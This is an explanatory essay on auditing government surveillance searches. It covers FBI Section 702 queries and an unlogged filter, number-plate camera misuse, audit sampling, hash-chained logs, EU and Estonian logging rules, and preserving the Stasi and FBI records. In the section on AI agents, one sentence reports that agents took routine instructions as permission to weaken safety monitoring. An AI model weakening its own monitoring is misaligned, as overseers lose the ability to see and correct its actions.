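A change in the software's default setting explains much more. Until mid-2021, the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out. The FBI chose this default so that staff would not miss a threat, but some staff searched Americans' messages without knowing it. In June and August 2021 the FBI reversed the default. It also began to require a lawyer's approval for batch jobs of 100 or more searches. A batch job runs many searches at once under a single justification. Large batch jobs in an investigation of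 foreign hackers had caused most of the 2021 peak. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General lists improper batch jobs on people arrested during the 2020 protests and on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

The FBI took longer to get staff to record useful reasons for their searches. In 2018 the surveillance court criticised it for not requiring staff to explain searches for Americans in writing, which the CIA and the NSA did require. The FBI added a menu of ready-made reasons in 2019. In 2021 the court doubted that picking a reason from the menu explained anything, and the FBI then required an explanation in the user's own words. Since September 2023 users have had to write the explanation before they search.

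The 90 per cent drop in 2024 is harder to explain. A law passed that April required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American, and required the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence credits technical and policy controls and "individual caution" with keeping the number low.

About half of the 2025 increase came from searches logged as looking for evidence that might help defendants, which prosecutors must give them. These searches rose from 113 to 1,083, according to The American Prospect. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told the magazine that either the FBI had become much more diligent about defendants' rights or it was misusing the category, and she suspects misuse. The totals cannot show which is true, but an auditor could match each search to a criminal case.

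### The filter that kept no record

The counts for 2024 and 2025 are also incomplete. Roughly speaking, an FBI system's "advanced filter function" let an analyst reading the messages of the cousin in Beirut open a list of everyone in contact with him, select the woman in Detroit and read her messages to him. The system did not treat this as a query, so it kept no record and required neither a reason nor a lawyer's approval.

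The National Security Division learned of the filter in August 2024 and eventually concluded that each selection was a query. Its lawyers have found several troublesome functions over the years by watching FBI staff work. For the filter, they had no past data to check. They thought most of the searches would have met the legal standard, because each narrowed an earlier search that presumably had. That is plausible, but a proper search for a foreign target doesn't establish a good reason to read a particular American's messages.

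The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and promised to notify the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court if it wanted to use the filter again. The court recorded both facts in its opinion of 18 March 2025 and approved the programme for another year. The FBI then rebuilt the filter to log each use and switched it back on later that year.

On 17 March 2026 the court renewed its approval but objected to filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse*. The New York Times reported that the agencies would have to redesign the tools. In the court's view, narrowing a foreigner's messages to those of one American counts as a search for that American. The Justice Department decided to appeal, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power*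 (2026).

The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), which relies on press reports, says the FBI had been using a second, similar tool, seemingly with the Justice Department's approval. The ruling is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell how this tool differs from the one the FBI rebuilt.

*Trump Admin Misses Friday Deadline to Declassify Alarming FISA Court Opinion* (Demand Progress, 2026) reports that the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for the ruling's release within 15 days and that the government missed that deadline in May. The 180-day legal limit passed in September. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) argues that the government is breaking the law to hide its misconduct. EPIC sued for the ruling on 24 November.

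ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) reports that reviewers check all the FBI's searches for Americans and find 98.9 per cent of them compliant. That figure covers only searches that the FBI logged and labelled correctly. In a December 2024 quarterly report, the government listed 2,275 FBI searches for Americans and another 56 that staff had wrongly recorded as not concerning Americans. A mislabelled search can escape both approval by a lawyer and the full audit.

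### Audit fatigue

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General also heard that "audit fatigue" was making some FBI staff unwilling to search at all. Witnesses said colleagues disliked the forms and the follow-up questions, and feared discipline, which some called "FISA jail", for honest mistakes. They worried that the FBI could miss a threat as a result.

This evidence is second-hand. None of the interviewees who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves, and nobody had analysed why the numbers fell. It is also hard to know what the FBI lost. Only 28 per cent of its searches for Americans in 2025 returned anything, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*.

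Some of the burden is avoidable, because the Justice Department's lawyers and the FBI's audit office review the same searches. The audit office's national security unit had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General sensibly wants the lawyers to keep checking every search and the auditors to concentrate on other risks.

Just Security argues that requiring warrants would also relieve audit fatigue, because a judge would simply refuse a weak application. That would reduce agents' fear of discipline, but applying for a warrant is probably more work than filling in the present form.

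### Searches for number plates

Logs from Flock's number-plate cameras have exposed far more misuse to the public, largely because many organisations hold copies. When one police department searches the national network, the search also appears in the logs of other departments whose cameras it covers. Anyone can make a public records request to any of those departments to see it.

In May 2025 the news site 404 Media used a log from Danville, Illinois, to report more than 4,000 searches that local police had made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. Days later it reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for one woman, giving the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said her family was worried about her safety, but documents released later showed that deputies had opened a "death investigation"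 into the fetus.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation analysed more than 12 million logged searches by over 3,900 agencies. It reported in November 2025 that more than 50 agencies had together run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Some of these searches may have concerned real crimes at a demonstration.

In early 2026 prosecutors in Milwaukee charged a police officer with misconduct. They alleged that he had searched almost 180 times for the number plates of someone he was dating and that person's former partner, giving "investigation" as the reason. One of the two had found the searches on a website that collects released Flock logs.

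The Milwaukee case shows that a vague reason is of little use, since an officer could enter the same word for any search. The Texas deputies' search came to light because someone had typed an honest explanation, and officers who know that journalists read the logs may write less. The log can also identify the wrong searcher. In Palos Heights, Illinois, a federal drug agent reportedly ran immigration searches with a local detective's password.

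404 Media reported in January 2026 that police departments had exposed the targets of millions of searches by releasing logs without properly blacking out the number plates. A public version should leave out the plates but keep the agency, the reason and a code for each officer, so that readers can notice when an officer runs the same kind of search 180 times.

### How many entries to check

Auditors can check a random sample of searches, and the formula is the same as for planted records in a test of deletion. If 1 per cent of all searches are improper, it gives:

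| Searches checked | Chance of finding at least one |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 500 | 99% |

This assumes that the auditor recognises every improper search they check. If the auditor wrongly accepts a plausible reason half the time, the chance of detection with 300 checks falls to 78 per cent.

One per cent is a realistic rate. In reviews of 17 FBI divisions, Justice Department lawyers found that 171 of 19,364 searches, or 0.9 per cent, did not meet the standard, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. But 46 of the 171 came from one division, where 11.6 per cent of searches failed. A sample from the whole FBI could easily have missed that division's high failure rate, so auditors should sample each office separately.

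Random checks can reveal widespread carelessness but are likely to miss a single deliberate abuse. If one of the FBI's 7,413 searches in 2025 was an attempt to find something embarrassing about a senator, a random check of 300 would have had a 4 per cent chance of including it. Auditors can improve the odds by always checking searches for politicians, journalists and officers' relatives. Software could also compare the stated reason for every search with the records opened. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended in 2023 that the FBI explore machine learning for its audits, but the FBI's main search system is so old that adding new technology is difficult.

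Auditors cannot find a search that the system never logged, however many log entries they check. The FBI's filter was therefore a worse failure than an error rate of a few per cent. Auditors also need to test the search software by running searches through every menu and button and checking that each search appears in the log.

### Making changes to a log visible

An official who abuses an archive may also try to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

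1. When the first search takes place, the system writes an entry and calculates its fingerprint.
2. For the second search, it joins the first fingerprint to the new entry and calculates the fingerprint of both together.
3. It continues in the same way, so each fingerprint depends on every earlier entry.
4. Every hour, the system sends the latest fingerprint to several outsiders, such as a court and a data protection authority.
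5. An auditor later recalculates the whole chain and compares the result with the outsiders' copies.

In a simplified version, each entry is a number. To get the new fingerprint, the system multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the entry and keeps the last two digits. The first calculation uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Original log | Fingerprint | Edited log | Fingerprint |
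| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 45 | 29 | 46 | 30 |
| Third | 30 | 33 | 30 | 40 |

The court's copy of the fingerprint is 33, so the edited log fails the check. Someone tampering with the log could still pass this simplified check by also changing the third entry to 23, which brings the fingerprint back to 33. With real hash functions, finding such a correction is computationally infeasible.

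The fourth step is essential because somebody who controls the computer can change an old entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints in seconds, but cannot change the copies that the court already has. An official could still remove an entry made since the last hourly copy. The outsiders don't have to see any names, because the fingerprint doesn't reveal what the entries contain.

A hash chain proves only that nobody has altered the entries. It can't reveal that a stated reason is false or that a search was never logged. To prevent missing entries, engineers can set up the tamper-resistant device that holds the crypto-shredding keys so that it decrypts a record only after writing a log entry. Even a forgotten filter tool would then have to go through the device. However, searches of a decrypted copy kept elsewhere would still go unlogged, just as that copy would survive deletion.

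### When an AI agent does the searching

The FBI ran about 20 searches a day in 2025. An AI agent running one search a second would match that year's total in about two hours, perhaps while answering a single question. If the agency counted the question as one query, the statistics would omit nearly everything the agent did, but counting every search would produce more entries than human auditors could read.

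The best solution is to log both levels, recording the official's instruction and reason and, under them, every search the agent ran, every record it opened and the model version. An auditor could then sample whole tasks and see where the agent went beyond the instruction. Agencies could also treat each task as a batch job and have a lawyer approve it in advance. Batch jobs are now rare at the FBI, where the number fell from 51 in the spring of 2022 to 5 in the autumn of 2024.

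An earlier FBI problem shows why the log has to distinguish software from people. Automatic alerts in one FBI system put markings on stored messages, and the deletion software could keep a marked message longer as if somebody had reviewed it. The FBI could not determine how much it had kept too long, because it could not tell which markings came from the alerts.

The Government Surveillance Reform Act would define a query as the use of any terms to retrieve information, "whether manually or by automated means", according to the summary from Senator Lee's office. The system would have to record the terms, the date, the facts that justify the search and the employee responsible. For an automated search, the responsible employee is the one who was its "proximate cause", a legal term for someone whose action led to the search directly enough to be held responsible for it. Another record would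 show who opened an American's protected information, when and on what legal basis. The same rules would apply to foreign intelligence collected outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

This is a clear improvement, particularly because it requires a record of every query, so a wrong label would no longer keep a search out of the log. It would probably cover the FBI's filter too, since the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that selecting a person used her account as a search term. Three problems remain:

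- An agent might retrieve all of a foreigner's messages with one query and then pick out the Americans as it reads. No new search term is involved, so a government lawyer could say there was no second query. Goitein suggested to The American Prospect that the definition should cover any search for Americans' information "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved".
- It may be unclear who caused an automated search if one employee wrote the program, another scheduled it and a third reads the results.
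- The bill's summary does not mention a list of the records opened, which was the field that exposed the officer in Elena Marsh's town.

AI can also make the reason field less informative. The FBI's audit office has developed a tool that scores the risk of a proposed search, and its developers were exploring machine learning to help staff write compliant justifications. That help could prevent honest mistakes, but it could also make an improper search look justified.

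OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, so a search agent should not be able to edit or switch off its own log.

### Logging duties in the EU and Estonia

The EU's 2016 directive on police data requires automated police systems to log each time someone collects, changes, consults, discloses, combines or erases personal data. For consultations and disclosures, the log must show the reason, the time and, as far as possible, who was responsible. The data protection authority can demand to see the logs. The directive also limits what the logs may be used for, which partly answers German officials' worry that managers will use them to monitor staff.

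The directive covers some things the American bill leaves out, including the combination of databases and the erasure of records. But it sets no minimum time for keeping the logs and does not cover national security. Governments could delay applying the duty to older systems until May 2023, and in exceptional cases until May 2026.

Estonia lets citizens read part of the log. Its Data Tracker, on the state's online portal, shows residents which public bodies have used their data in connected databases, and when. A citizen often knows better than an auditor whether a search makes sense. If Marsh saw that the police had opened her file on 12 March, she could ask them why.

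Letting residents see who has searched for them can expose misuse even if few of them check. If 2 per cent do, an officer who improperly looks up 100 residents has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one who checks. However, not every database is connected to the system that shows residents these searches, and the authorities can hide searches made for a criminal investigation. Intelligence agencies could not show people current searches without warning real spies, but they could disclose many of those searches after a few years.

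### A government that controls the auditors

A log does not restrain a government that controls the people who read it. Officials can enter "national security" as the reason for every search, and auditors can approve them all, while the hash chain stays intact. Such a government could also use the log to find disloyal staff, for example by checking who had searched for the president's friends.

Auditors can also lose their independence or resources under an elected government. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. In March 2025 the FBI told its audit office that the office would lose its separate status and its assistant director's post. The assistant director resigned in April. The Justice Department's legal duty to audit every FBI search for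 an American ended no later than April 2026.

The log would be harder to ignore if copies went to a court and a parliamentary committee that the opposition helps to run, but only while those bodies can still act. During Hoover's time in charge, the FBI's records of its political name checks did not help the people he had looked up. The Church Committee used those records to reconstruct many of the checks in 1975, three years after his death.

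## Keeping evidence of state abuse when files are deleted

A surveillance file can harm the person it describes, but it may also be the only proof of what officials did to them. A retention limit destroys that proof too, which is probably the strongest argument against having one. If the FBI had deleted everything after six years, it would have had no files from before 1969 when the Church Committee investigated COINTELPRO in 1975. The lost records would have included the 1964 letter to Martin Luther King and the 1960 name checks on the Knoxville council.

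The argument for keeping files as evidence is weaker while a dictatorship is still in power, because a file is useful as evidence only if someone outside the agency can read it. Until 1989 the Stasi's files mostly harmed people. Once the regime began to fall, they could be used against the officers who had written them.

### The destruction and rescue of the Stasi files

Erich Mielke, East Germany's minister for state security, gave the first order to destroy files on 6 November 1989, three days before the Berlin Wall opened, according to Legner's *Commissioner for the Stasi Files* (2003). Officers burned, pulped and shredded documents, and tore up many more by hand and bagged them to destroy later. The orders were meant to remove traces of unlawful acts and of people's identities, though officers also destroyed everyday paperwork.

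People noticed smoke over Stasi offices and saw trucks taking files to paper mills. On 4 December 1989 citizens occupied the Stasi office in Erfurt, and on 15 January 1990 demonstrators stormed the Berlin headquarters. The regular police and even some Stasi officers helped them secure buildings, while other Stasi officers went on destroying files. Nobody has yet worked out how much was lost.

More destruction followed in the first half of 1990, this time with the approval of the interim government and the Round Table, where the opposition negotiated with those in power. Both agreed under pressure and despite some resistance.

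The Stasi's foreign intelligence service destroyed nearly all its files, arguing that it had to protect its agents abroad. Some citizen activists urged officers to do so. The citizens' committee in Leipzig ignored the instructions to destroy files and saved the local ones. Soutschek (2025) writes in *From scraps of paper to mountains of files* that a copy of the service's personnel files up to 1988, known as Rosenholz, reached the CIA and later the German authorities. So for years the destruction kept this information from Germans whom the service had spied on, while the CIA had a copy.

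The authorities also destroyed card indexes of people entering and leaving East Germany. This complied with accepted data protection rules, according to the Bundesarchiv's *The Reconstruction of Torn Documents*.

In February 1990 the citizens' committees let officials destroy the Stasi's electronic data about individuals, which activists feared someone could quickly reuse. The same information was on file cards, so the decision removed only quick access to it, as Legner notes. That still protected people as long as the cards had to be searched by hand.

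### The Stasi Records Act

Helmut Kohl's West German government wanted to destroy a large part of the Stasi files and close most of the rest for at least thirty years. It had some reason to worry about privacy, because in May 1990 the magazine *Quick* had begun printing West German politicians' phone conversations that the Stasi had tapped. West German intelligence services were also trying to get files, mostly covertly.

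In September 1990 the painter Bärbel Bohley and other activists occupied rooms in the former Stasi headquarters and demanded that victims get access to the files. Bohley began a hunger strike. The two German governments then agreed that a united Germany would pass a new law on the files, based on the principles of the one East Germany's parliament had adopted in August.

The Stasi Records Act followed in December 1991. It put the files under an independent commissioner elected by parliament because, as Jedlitschka explains, people had to be able to trust that politicians could not misuse the files. The table summarises the main rules in BStU's *Stasi Records Act* (2017), an English translation from the commissioner's office.

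| Who asks | What they may see or use |
| --- | --- |
| Someone the Stasi spied on | Their own file, without other victims' personal details, and the real names of informers who were adults at the time |
| A former officer or informer | Their own personnel file; their reports only if they have a legitimate reason |
| Researchers and journalists | Mainly files on Stasi staff and on public figures in their public role, and anonymised copies |
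| Bodies vetting ministers, members of parliament, judges, senior officials and some others | Whether the person worked for the Stasi as an adult |
| Police and prosecutors | Files needed to investigate the regime's crimes and certain serious offences, or to prevent an imminent serious threat |
| Intelligence services | No personal data about people the Stasi spied on, except some data about intelligence staff |

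In general, nobody may use information to a person's disadvantage if the Stasi gathered it by spying on them. This ban doesn't apply to the criminal investigations in the table, so the police have some access even to this archive. Intelligence services had to hand over any Stasi files on victims without keeping copies. Archive staff must record the reason each time they access a file. Publishing a victim's personal data from the files without consent can lead to three years in prison.

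Vetting was the most disputed use. Legner, who was the commissioner's spokesman from 1996 to 2000, writes that it divided the country because it mostly affected people from the East. Parliament originally allowed vetting for fifteen years but has extended the period three times, and vetting is now allowed until the end of 2030.

Under the original Act, victims would also later have been able to have their names removed from the files. Parliament postponed this right twice and abolished it in 2002, before anyone could use it. The Stasi Records Archive now always keeps files on victims and Stasi staff. Most of what it has thrown away has been duplicates, packing material and empty forms.

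In the early 1990s the office often received more than 400,000 applications and requests of all kinds a year. Three decades later, people were still making about 30,000 applications a year to see personal files, including about 20,000 first applications. Many people evidently want to know what happened to them long after any ordinary retention period would have ended.

### Putting torn files back together

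About 16,000 bags of hand-torn Stasi files survived. Since the 1990s, archive staff have reassembled 1.7 million pages from 600 bags by hand. The pages include evidence of the Stasi's persecution of the dissidents Robert Havemann and Jürgen Fuchs, and have helped clear people's names. The Bundesarchiv estimates that the remaining bags hold 40 to 55 million pages. At the average pace of the past thirty years, reassembling them would take at least 700 years.

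In 2007 a German research institute, Fraunhofer IPK, started a pilot project to scan the pieces and match them by computer. Its software worked in principle but never reached the planned rate of 80 per cent automatic reconstruction. The project recovered about 91,000 pages from 23 bags and cost about 6.5 million euros, or roughly 71 euros a page, though this includes developing the technology. Scanning stopped in 2014 and reassembly in 2016.

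Reconstructing the torn files became a legal duty when the archive moved to the Bundesarchiv in 2021. The Bundesarchiv (2025) planned to restart the computer project but listed it among the tasks it lacked money for. Modern image-matching software would probably do much better than the pilot, but someone still has to flatten and scan several hundred million scraps. Tearing paper at best delays recovery, so an agency that wants to delete records securely should not rely on it.

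### What the FBI kept out of its files

FBI agents broke into homes and offices for decades without warrants. An internal memorandum from 1966 described how the "Do Not File" procedure hid this:

1. The head of a field office asked headquarters for permission.
2. An official at headquarters wrote a memorandum marked "Do Not File", which Hoover or his deputy approved.
3. Headquarters kept the memorandum in an assistant director's office, outside the numbered files.
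4. The field office kept its own record in a safe until the next inspection and then destroyed it.

The FBI memorandum called the break-ins "clearly illegal". A clerk who searched the central index would have found no trace of them, so the clerk could truthfully report finding no record and the FBI could deny having one. The FBI told the Church Committee about at least 238 break-ins against fourteen domestic targets between 1942 and 1968, but said it could not give an accurate total.

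Some papers survived in the FBI's New York office and came out in 1976 in a lawsuit by the Socialist Workers Party. They revealed 92 break-ins at the party's offices between 1960 and 1966. In 1986 a judge awarded the party $264,000 for the break-ins and the FBI's other operations against it.

After FBI director J. Edgar Hoover died in 1972, his secretary, Helen Gandy, destroyed the files he had labelled personal. She testified that they contained only private correspondence, but nobody can now check her claim.

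Both the Stasi and the FBI destroyed records that officials had selected. Automatic expiry stops officials from picking out the papers that incriminate them, but they can still wait for the evidence to expire. A retention law should therefore let a court or an independent inspector stop the deletion of specific records when there are signs of abuse, even if nobody has sued yet.

### Ways to keep evidence without keeping everything

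Suppose an agency has files on six million people, as many as the Stasi's central index covered. A later government ignores the law and uses AI to search whatever files still exist.

| Method | Evidence that survives | What the new government could search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving the files to an independent archive | Complete files | Files on all six million people |
| Giving people notice and a copy before deletion | Whatever people choose to keep | No central store, except perhaps a list of recipients |
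| Keeping orders and logs for longer | Who ordered, approved and carried out searches and operations | Names and some details of targets |
| Keeping a sealed random sample of 1 per cent | Examples of how the agency worked | Files on about 60,000 people |

The best general rule for an agency that is still operating is probably to keep its orders and logs for longer. An independent archive makes more sense after a regime has fallen, when the agency no longer exists and victims need complete files.

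### An independent archive

A law that closes an archive to the police protects people only while it stays in force. A new majority in parliament could repeal the Stasi Records Act, and the archive is becoming much easier to search. By mid-2025 staff had scanned more than four million F 16 name cards, over 70 per cent of those that survive in Berlin. The Bundesarchiv is training AI to read details such as names, birth dates and registration numbers on the cards. It also has a database of more than 34 million entries for finding people in the records.

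Staff handled about 364,500 searches for individuals in two years. Scanning the cards speeds up their answers and protects the originals, but it also restores the quick access that the citizens' committees gave up in 1990.

The danger from these files is probably modest, since the newest are about 37 years old and few people could now be punished for having opposed East Germany. Details of illnesses or affairs could still be used for blackmail. An archive of last year's emails would be far more dangerous.

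Sealing the files has a similar weakness, because a government can try to end a seal early, even one that people have relied on for decades. A judge had sealed the FBI's King tapes until 2027, but in 2025 the Justice Department asked a court to open the sealed records early. The civil rights organisation King had led objected, though historians may have good reasons to want the records.

If a court held half of each encryption key, a new minister could not open all the files alone, but a government that controlled both the archive and the court still could.

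### Notice before deletion

Before deleting a file on an identified person, an agency could tell that person it exists and offer them a copy with other people's details removed. The evidence would then be spread among many homes, where no single AI search could reach it. People who never suspected they were under surveillance would also find out, whereas people see their Stasi files only if they think to apply.

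Notifying people would have worked fairly well for John Catt, whose name the police knew, but it works badly for intercepted messages that nobody has read. To notify the woman in Detroit, the NSA would first have to open her email, work out who she was and find her address, which would itself invade her privacy. An agency also can't notify a suspected spy during an investigation, though it could do so later.

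The agency should not keep a permanent list of the people it has notified. A hostile government could use the list to visit them and demand the copies.

### Orders and logs

Much of the best evidence about COINTELPRO came from the FBI's own proposals and approvals. An agency could delete raw messages after one or five years but keep orders, approvals and search logs for thirty years. Investigators could then learn who authorised an operation and which records officials opened, though not always what those records contained.

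These papers can also harm the people the agency targeted. A plan to break up someone's marriage describes the marriage, and a log of searches for dissidents identifies them. The agency could replace targets' names with random codes, have a court keep the key that links codes to names, and remove other personal details not needed to prove what officials did.

The "Do Not File" papers show the main weakness of this method, which is that officials planning something illegal have a reason not to write a proper order. Automatic logs are harder to avoid. Even if nobody had written down the plan, the log might show that an officer opened the file of an activist's husband the day before the husband received an anonymous letter.

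### Sealed samples

A random sample of files is better at proving a widespread practice than an injury to one person. If an agency abused 300 people, each with a separate file, a 1 per cent sample has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of their files. But on average 297 of the 300 would lose their files, and perhaps their only chance of compensation. Outsiders would have to choose the sample, or the agency could leave out its worst cases.

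In the 1970s the US National Archives approved FBI plans to destroy many field office files without examining the files themselves. Historians, activists and others sued, and in 1980 a federal judge stopped the destruction. Archivists then inspected thousands of files and drew up a new plan that kept samples of routine cases and every case they considered exceptional.

Keeping exceptional files makes sense for historical research, because a random sample would probably have missed King's. But these files are often about the best-known critics and politicians, and a hostile government would most want to search them.
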